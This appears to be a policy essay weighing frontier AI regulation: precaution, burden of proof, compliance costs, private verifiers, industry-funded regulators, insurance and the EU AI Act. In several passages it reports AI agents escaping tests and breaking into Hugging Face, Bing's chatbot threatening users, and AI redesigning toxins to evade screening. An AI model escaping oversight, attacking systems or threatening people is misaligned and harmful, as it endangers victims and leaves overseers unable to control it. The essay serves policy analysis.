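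Broughel gives the example of golden rice in *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation. Scientists engineered the rice to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and by some estimates European-style rules on modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years.

Some defenders of the precautionary principle keep its strong form. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) argues that shifting the burden of proof makes it clear to firms that they must research the risks of their products. Others confine the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm, so that it no longer applies to every small risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version, under which people should choose the option whose worst outcome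 is least bad. It applies only if nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, the other options could end in an unacceptable outcome, the threat is realistic, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.

The last condition is hard to meet for AI as a whole, since people who hope AI will produce cures for their diseases care a great deal about those gains. Delaying one model by a few months comes much closer to meeting it, because most of the benefits would still arrive.

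The paralysis can also return when a catastrophe is possible with or without the precaution. Broughel warns that a pause might hold back careful developers while a rogue state or a terrorist group carried on. Daniel Steel, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, requires that the principle not recommend a precaution it would also forbid. If a pause were about as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, his version could not recommend it. The confined principle therefore gives clear advice mainly when a small sacrifice might prevent an irreversible disaster.

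### Who has to prove what

A regulator can mistakenly restrict a harmless model (a false alarm) or allow a dangerous one (a miss). For a given amount of evidence, reducing one kind of mistake usually means accepting more of the other. For example, a virus scanner that catches every malicious program will probably block some harmless ones.

Scientists usually guard more carefully against false alarms than against missed effects, because a false result misleads everyone who builds on it. Many supporters of precaution think regulators should do the opposite, because a hazard that regulators miss may kill people.

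The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Active Site's laboratory experiment, for example, found no clear difference between beginners with AI models and beginners without them. If the government had to prove that models help beginners make a virus, these results would not be enough, and the models would stay on sale. But the experiment was too small to settle the question, so developers would also fail if they had to prove that models do not help, and the models would be kept off the market.

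Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence is produced. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company may deliberately avoid studying its product if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. Requiring the company to show safety gives it a reason to run the tests. The rule can set a standard of proof that a careful developer could meet. It need not demand proof of complete safety, which critics usually say is impossible.

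The authority and the developer can also share the burden of proof. The authority would have to present some evidence that a kind of model could do serious harm, and the developer would then have to supply information about its own model before releasing it. This suits frontier AI better than placing the whole burden on one side, because each side knows things that the other does not.

False alarms seem easier to correct than misses, because an authority can lift a restriction but cannot recall published model weights. But mistaken restrictions may last longer than they should, because everyone can see the mistake when a dangerous product kills people, while nobody can identify the patients a blocked product would have saved.

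### A choice with invented numbers

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Six months of tests would certainly reveal any danger, but the delay would cost society €10 million in lost benefits. The table gives the costs in millions of euros.

| Choice | If the model is harmless | If the model is dangerous | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and test | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Release; moderate harm until the developer withdraws the model after a year | 0 | 500 | 5 |
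| Release; harm ten times as severe, also for a year | 0 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Publish the weights; moderate harm every year for ten years | 0 | 5,000 | 50 |

If the harm would be moderate and the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it leads to a smaller average loss than delaying it. If the harm would be ten times as severe, delaying leads to the smaller loss. Delaying also leads to the smaller loss in the last row, where the harm is the same as in the second row but nobody can stop it.

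A regulator can use such a table without knowing the exact probability of danger. Delay is worthwhile if that probability is above 2% in the moderate case, or above 0.2% in the other two. Experts who can't agree on a figure may still agree on whether it is above 0.2%.

Waiting has another advantage that the averages don't include. The developer can still publish the weights after a delay, but it can't undo their publication. If the regulator expects to learn a lot in the next six months, keeping that choice open may be worth more than the €10 million.

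Someone who looked only at the worst outcomes would always choose the delay, because €10 million is less than €500 million. They would choose it even if the chance of danger were one in a million, which would make the average harm in the moderate case only €500. A precautionary rule that ignores probability entirely is therefore hard to defend, and supporters of precaution usually also require the threat to be plausible.

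### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A calculation that does include probability has the opposite weakness, because a large enough disaster can outweigh almost anything. If each death is valued at $10 million, the extinction of all 8.2 billion people would be a loss of $82 quadrillion. Eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then be worth $82 million, but nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance.

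Broughel calls this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward in exchange for his wallet. The victim can't rule out that the promise is true, and the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Broughel wants regulators to demand empirical evidence that a problem exists and that the proposed remedy would work, to avoid being "bankrupted while chasing phantom risks".

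Broughel makes an exception for risks that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He writes that it would be reasonable to restrict access to software that would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. He and many supporters of strict rules therefore disagree less about the principle than about what current models can do.

His general preference for adapting to problems over preventing them is less convincing. He lists eight scenarios for highly advanced AI and notes that adapting is the better choice in four and prevention is clearly better in none. But counting scenarios doesn't measure how likely each one is, and in one of the four, such AI is impossible.

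Few estimates of AI risk are as small as the objection requires. Lewis (2023) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. The estimates in the surveys of researchers and forecasters were thousands of times higher. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to make the case for preventing catastrophes, without counting the value of countless future generations, which is where the most extreme numbers come from.

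But the essay *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026) argues that the relevant probability is the chance that acting makes a difference, not the chance of disaster. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and an audit law would remove a thousandth of that risk, the law has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing it. That is well above one in a million, but a law that doesn't reduce the risk has no value, however likely the catastrophe is. Broughel's demand for evidence that the remedy works is therefore reasonable even for people who think the risk is high.

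Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks and argues that American agencies should still estimate costs and benefits. He argues that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. For example, a person invited to a restaurant during an epidemic must either go or stay home, and either choice implies a view of the danger. If the result depends on a tiny chance of a vast loss, he would also require the agency to justify its decision in words, so that others can challenge the reasoning.

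### How much evidence to ask for

In 2024, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood the marginal risk of AI. A good reason for such caution is that a rule based on a wrong guess can burden everyone and miss the real danger.

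*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory. A good record can be misleading too, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

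Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay action. Studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. Bommasani and colleagues write that in 1954 tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while their own research confirmed the danger. The first American rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packets saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

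Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for their American trade association linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and later company models predicted global warming quite accurately. The industry kept telling the public that the science was uncertain.

The tobacco and oil cases are good evidence that companies may hide what they know. They are weaker evidence about AI catastrophe, because those companies concealed strong findings, and nobody has shown that AI companies are hiding anything comparable. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives. The warnings also proved right in both cases, whereas in genetic engineering, biologists were more worried than they needed to be, and the authorities later relaxed the rules. Even that example partly supports early action, since the rules were easy to loosen once the evidence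 came in.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 measures includes registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

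They also complain that five of the seventeen researchers did not disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong. The two sides agree more than the quarrel suggests, because the 2024 article also called for a registry and incident reporting, although it did not say what regulators should do about them.

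Its first author, Rishi Bommasani, was then a lead writer of the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024 and received in June 2025. The California report uses a broad definition of evidence that includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with other industries. It recommends public disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm after release. It does not endorse or oppose any bill.

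### Too early or too late

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote with support from 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". Early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if models improve suddenly (quoted in Bommasani et al.).

The same edition found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, and biased systems, and unclear but growing evidence of risk from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. By late 2026, British officials were reporting a marked rise in AI-driven cyberattacks, and models had broken into real organisations. A government that had waited in early 2025 for proof about hacking, and then taken two years to pass a law, would have had no rules in place when the attacks increased.

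David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The internet's designers, for example, built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, although researchers were warning about security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a self-copying program, intended only to count the connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10% of them. Businesses later built on the same design, and many of its weaknesses remained.

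One answer to both dilemmas is to collect information first and impose binding limits later. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Anthropic's Amodei has moved in this direction, from supporting transparency rules to calling for binding ones.

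Information about a risk is of little use unless someone has to act on it. Americans learned of the link between smoking and cancer long before their government did much about it. Legislators could make such delays less likely by stating in advance what each finding would require. For example, a law could require a developer to keep a model on its own servers if outside testers find that the model more than doubles beginners' success at making a virus. The limit may turn out to be wrong, so legislators would need a way to revise it.

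The approach also fails if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself. A commentary on the news site Semafor in August 2026 notes that air travel took decades of new rules and better technology to become safe, and that safety tests depend on lessons from past mistakes. It adds that anyone who believes AI could permanently escape human control must see it as the first technology that is too dangerous to make safe by learning from mistakes. For that risk, process rules would work only if they produced a warning early enough to act on. Near misses such as the Hugging Face attack might provide one, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

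### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics think governments should worry less about future AI catastrophes because the subject draws attention away from people AI already harms. In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter ignored the harm AI companies were already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic images and text, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

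Their strongest point is that nobody has to answer today for a powerful machine that may one day act on its own, whereas present harms follow from the decisions of particular companies, which a government can regulate now. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 added that warnings of doom encourage countries to race one another and let company executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Researchers can partly test whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried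 about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time and staff and may pass only one major AI law in several years. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect.

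The other common reply is that many of the remedies are the same. Casper and colleagues designed their 15 measures to apply to any risk. An incident-reporting system can record a wrong diagnosis as well as a break-in, and whistleblowers can reveal discrimination as well as a failed safety test. Gebru and colleagues also wanted developers to disclose more about their systems and training data.

However, the remedies overlap only if the law covers the systems that cause each kind of harm. Screening DNA orders doesn't help someone rejected for a job because of a biased hiring program, and a reporting duty limited to frontier models would probably not cover that program either.

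## What strict regulation costs, and the lighter alternatives

A law that covers the right systems can still fail the proportionality test if it is stricter than it needs to be (the necessity step) or if its burdens outweigh its benefits (the balancing step). Governments have regulated medicines, nuclear reactors and banks strictly for decades, and have sometimes left part of the work to private bodies, so these fields offer evidence on both steps.

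### Waiting for approval

Patients can die while a regulator reviews a drug that would have saved them. Until 1992, the FDA, the American drug regulator, took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug. Congress then set deadlines and let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In the decade to 2022, the median was about 9.9 months, according to Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that the agency approved in that period and later withdrew as unsafe.

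Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, so much of the earlier delay came from understaffing. An AI regulator could easily have the same problem. Thomas (2026) estimates in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than a civil servant.

How much a delay sets a developer back also depends on whether it applies only to release or to internal use as well. Suppose a developer builds a new model every six months, each with the help of the last. If every model has to wait two months before release, customers are always two months behind. But if the developer can't use the model internally during those two months either, each cycle takes eight months, and after three years it has built four or five generations instead of six. The wait in Anthropic's November outline might cover internal use too. That would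 set developers back further, but it would also do more to delay dangerous capabilities, which is what supporters of the wait want.

### Nuclear building costs

Critics of strict regulation often blame it for the price of nuclear power. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of the increase. At recent plants, workers' hourly output was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

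Regulation's exact share of construction costs is hard to establish. If an inspector orders a crew to redo a weld, other crews may stand idle, and an analyst could blame the lost hours on either the rule or bad management.

Most of this wouldn't carry over to AI, because training a model involves no concrete or welding. But rule changes midway through a project would be a problem in both fields. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demanded changes to partly built plants. An AI developer that learned of a new requirement during a training run might also have to repeat expensive work.

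Strict regulation of AI, like that of nuclear power, may also lead people to switch to something worse. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that Germany's closure of reactors after the Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. Something similar may have happened on a small scale when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to a *Fortune* report listed in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because the safeguards on American models got in the way. The American companies had chosen those safeguards themselves, but a law that required stricter ones could push more users towards models without any safeguards.

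### What the rules might cost developers

A large firm can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more sales than a small one can. The Dodd-Frank Act tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis, and Abiri, who supports strong AI regulation, concedes that it raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. In a Mercatus Center survey of small banks, 90% reported higher compliance costs, and many had stopped offering some kinds of loan. Mercatus generally favours light regulation, and the banks had an interest in complaining.

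*Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, provides similar evidence about the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google.

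The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Together, these costs come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. But the estimate covered systems such as hiring software, and the proposal did not yet include rules for general-purpose models.

Thomas thinks the cost of taking part in a frontier AI regulator would be trivial compared with the cost of computing. A rough calculation supports him for the largest companies. If compliance took 50 engineers at $1 million each per year, it would cost $50 million a year. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, so this would be about 0.1% of its average yearly computing bill. For a developer that has just reached $500 million in revenue, the threshold for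 California's fullest duties, it would be 10% of revenue.

A delay could cost even the large company much more than the staff does. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, a 30-day review would cost its developer ten times as much as the 50 engineers. Society would lose less, because many customers would use an older model or a competitor's in the meantime.

### Who influences the regulator

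Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates, can happen without bribery. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) explains that officials in complicated technical fields find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. The FAA, for example, relied on Boeing staff to certify the 737 MAX.

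Ball worries at least as much about other lobbies. AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. If one agency could block any model, these groups would have a reason to press it for rules that protect their jobs, such as requiring a licensed professional to check the model's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts.

A narrow law would reduce this danger, because lawyers would gain little by lobbying an agency that could block a model only over risks of weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. But agencies' powers tend to grow, and the companies would still know more than the officials.

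### Whether strict rules hand the lead to rivals

In 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Many American politicians add that China would then take the lead. Abiri breaks this argument into three assumptions and rejects them all: that a lead gained by moving fast would last, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more to a country's security than hasty release takes away.

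His evidence on the first is good. On a public leaderboard where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn says nearly matched the top American models much sooner than many people had expected.

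However, a short lead is also easier to lose. A three-month review would use up more than half of a country's five-month lead. Whether that matters depends on what the country would have done with the time. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* describes a good use of it. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview and let companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase use it to repair flaws in important software. The lead was valuable here because the developer did not rush to release the model, so a review before release would not have wasted it.

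Delaying American AI releases may slow Chinese developers too. Many observers suspected that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models. If they are right, American releases also help Chinese developers.

Abiri's evidence that good rules don't slow companies down is weaker. He cites a British scheme in which financial firms try out new products under supervision. It cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and firms in the scheme raised about 15% more money. But the regulator chose which firms could take part, and a supervised trial is much lighter than a frontier AI licence. He also cites a survey about digital assets, not AI, in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help the market grow.

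China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, so American companies aren't competing with an unregulated rival. But the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months, which is a long time in this industry.

On the third assumption, Abiri argues that a country that abandons safeguards gives its adversaries the same dangerous abilities a little later, through leaks, theft and published models. This is a strong argument for making developers protect their weights, since better security would lengthen the country's lead. It applies less to a model that a foreign government builds for its own army, which Kahn points out would be beyond the reach of American rules on what companies may sell.

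The competition argument is therefore weak against security requirements and short tests, which cause little delay. It is much stronger against a long pause by one country, because competitors could use the time to catch up and the danger from their models would remain.

### Private verifiers

Ball objects to licensing partly because frontier models pose so many kinds of risk that he can't imagine a single body dealing with them all. He proposes that the government authorise several private organisations to check developers. A developer could choose one and submit to a higher standard of care than the law requires. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer for damages. The organisations would compete on cost and methods under government supervision.

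Ball also doubts that Congress would fund a public regulator properly. He notes that the bureau enforcing American export controls on AI chips is underfunded and has outdated computers, even though both parties support its work.

His objection about scope is strongest against a licence that covers every harm an AI model could cause. Amodei's proposal covers only four dangers, and an agency could hire separate experts for each. Private verifiers would need the same range of expertise, although several specialised bodies could each cover part of it.

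Private checking has a mixed record in other industries. Lorica (2026) recalls in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that banks paid the credit rating agencies that judged their securities before the financial crisis, and many bad mortgage investments got top grades. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for more than a century. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories too, so who pays can't fully explain why the rating agencies did worse. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in its early years, and they lost money when dangerous products passed. Fires were also common enough to expose bad testing. AI verifiers would lack both checks at first, because few insurers bear the losses from AI and the worst harms have not happened.

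Competition makes this worse if developers can choose the most lenient verifier. Ball includes safeguards against this. One option would be to remove legal protection from every developer that a careless verifier had approved, which would give developers a reason to choose a strict one.

California has adopted part of the idea. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law that sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations from January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his 2025 paper, sponsored the verification bill. But the provisions listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer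 Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, include no protection from lawsuits. Without that protection, developers have much less reason to volunteer, although some customers may insist on an independent assessment.

### Inspection by competitors

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams, which include experts from other companies, visit each plant and look for bad practices. The institute shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers.

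David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits the institute in the Los Angeles Times with making reactors safer and more profitable. He thinks that peer review works because the industry has the best experts, and that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. For AI, he would start with a few large companies in the United States and add others later.

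The nuclear companies had a strong reason to cooperate because they believed that another accident at any plant could turn the public against every plant. They supplied electricity in different regions and mostly did not compete, so they lost little by sharing safety improvements. AI developers compete for the same customers, who can move to another company after an accident. The developers guard their methods closely, and antitrust law may discourage them from sharing information directly. Victor doubts that any incident so far has been serious enough to make them regulate themselves.

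Peer review in the nuclear industry also had a government regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. The institute's pressure on the owner's board helped force out senior executives only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987.

Victor fears that the American government can no longer make such a threat credibly. Thomas reports, however, that in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted the controls after informal negotiations. The government can evidently stop a model. But a threat is more useful if companies know in advance what would trigger it, and in this case they had no settled rules to follow.

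### A regulator paid for by the industry

In July 2026, Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of its funding. The body would use regularly updated tests to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

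The plan attracted unusually wide support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a clear timetable for making them compulsory.

FINRA's record casts doubt on the idea. Kahn reports that its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits found at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

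Thomas thinks careful design could prevent much of this. He would give independent members a majority on the body's board, as FINRA does with 12 public members and 10 from the industry. He would fund the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. Above all, the supervising agency should be able to write a rule itself if the private body fails to produce an adequate one. This would give the companies a reason to act, since they would rather write the rule themselves.

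The American electricity industry shows why it matters that standards are compulsory. Reliability standards for power companies were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards. In 2005 Congress made such standards compulsory, with an industry body to write and enforce them under federal supervision.

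AI has some of what this model needs, because the leading companies are few and rich. But it lacks both a law that makes membership compulsory and a supervisor that understands the technology. Thomas notes that the SEC has long experience with private regulators but no expertise in cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre.

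The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan is lighter than licensing but gives much less protection, because the most reckless developer can stay out. The compulsory stage is a form of licensing in which a private body does the testing. That body might hire better staff and update its tests faster than a government agency, but developers would still need approval before release.

### Liability and insurance

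Compulsory insurance could make liability deter even developers that could not pay for a disaster themselves, but Lorica doubts that an insurance market would work with so little accident history. Courts would also have to decide whether the model's developer or the company that built a product on the model was at fault.

Nuclear power shows that a government can create such a market before there is much of an accident record. In 1957, Congress required reactor operators to buy the insurance available, capped their liability and promised public money for losses above the insurance. Since the 1970s, operators have had to cover those further losses together instead. Every operator must now contribute if an accident costs more than the first $500 million of insurance, and the total available is roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial reason to care how the others run their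 plants.

A similar pool could make AI companies share losses, which they don't do now. But it would be small compared with the harms people fear most. If six developers each promised $5 billion, the pool would total $30 billion, while COVID-19 cost the world trillions. Insurance suits cyberattacks much better, because they happen often enough for insurers to learn from them and a pool could cover the losses from most of them.

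### Stronger defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, would put more effort into the defences around AI than into restricting models, an approach they call resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing. An email filter or a bank has a better chance of stopping the fraud. They also warn that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect a large part of society.

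One defence against biological weapons is to screen orders for custom-made DNA. It works whether the buyer learned the method from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, and it restricts hardly anyone else. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, and American law does not yet require every supplier to check. The screening also needs constant updating. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the versions judged most likely to work.

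Software patches have similar limits. In May 2017, a self-spreading program called WannaCry disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Such defences work when someone finds the flaw before attackers do and everyone installs the patch in time.

Resilience often works best when combined with some restriction on models. Companies had time to repair their software with Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not released the model to everyone. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws.

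Better defences for DNA orders and known software flaws would easily pass the necessity test, but they don't make stricter rules unnecessary for every danger. Patching a hospital's software helps protect it from an escaped AI agent as well as from criminals, but it doesn't help a developer notice that its own model has escaped.

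## How the European Union, Britain and China have weighed present and speculative risks

The European Union (EU) has one law that covers both present harms and harms nobody has seen yet. Britain has passed laws against some present harms and depends on developers' cooperation to examine catastrophic risks. China regulates AI mainly by the type of service a company offers.

### Two approaches in one European law

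The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted uses of AI into four tiers. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the current tiers. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it) and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Companies may sell systems for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, if they control the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. In the third tier, companies must label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other AI, such as spam filters, is in the lowest tier and has no special requirements.

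The tiers mostly address harms that people had already seen, such as discrimination in hiring. The Commission acknowledged that there was little robust evidence of how common or serious these harms were, because hardly anyone was monitoring AI systematically. It relied heavily on a public consultation.

The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments added some in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties and wanted codes of conduct instead. The French and German governments wanted to protect two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Under the compromise reached in December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy,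 and developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Negotiators set the compute threshold for the further duties high enough to spare both start-ups.

Under the EU's AI Act, systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" damage to public health, safety or society as a whole, so the harm need not have happened. The Act's preamble mentions weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. It cites concerns that other international efforts had identified rather than experiments or accidents, of which there were few to cite in 2023.

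Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt them. They do not need a licence to release a model.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so the EU published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

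The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Before release, they send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, and in most cases they must have outside experts test it.

The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These periods begin only when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI did not work that out until a week after the Hugging Face attack had ended.

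The EU has a trigger for its rules but sets no threshold for acceptable risk, leaving companies to decide that for themselves. The Code requires them to define levels of risk by what a model can do, but not to estimate how likely a disaster is.

### What the Commission has enforced

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). But days before these powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff.

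The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

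It is unclear whether the Act covers the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts think the exemption applies here. A Commission official disagrees and argues that the Act can apply once a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given the Commission documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

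Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another argument from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who say the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission loses on both arguments, the Act will do little about models that escape before release.

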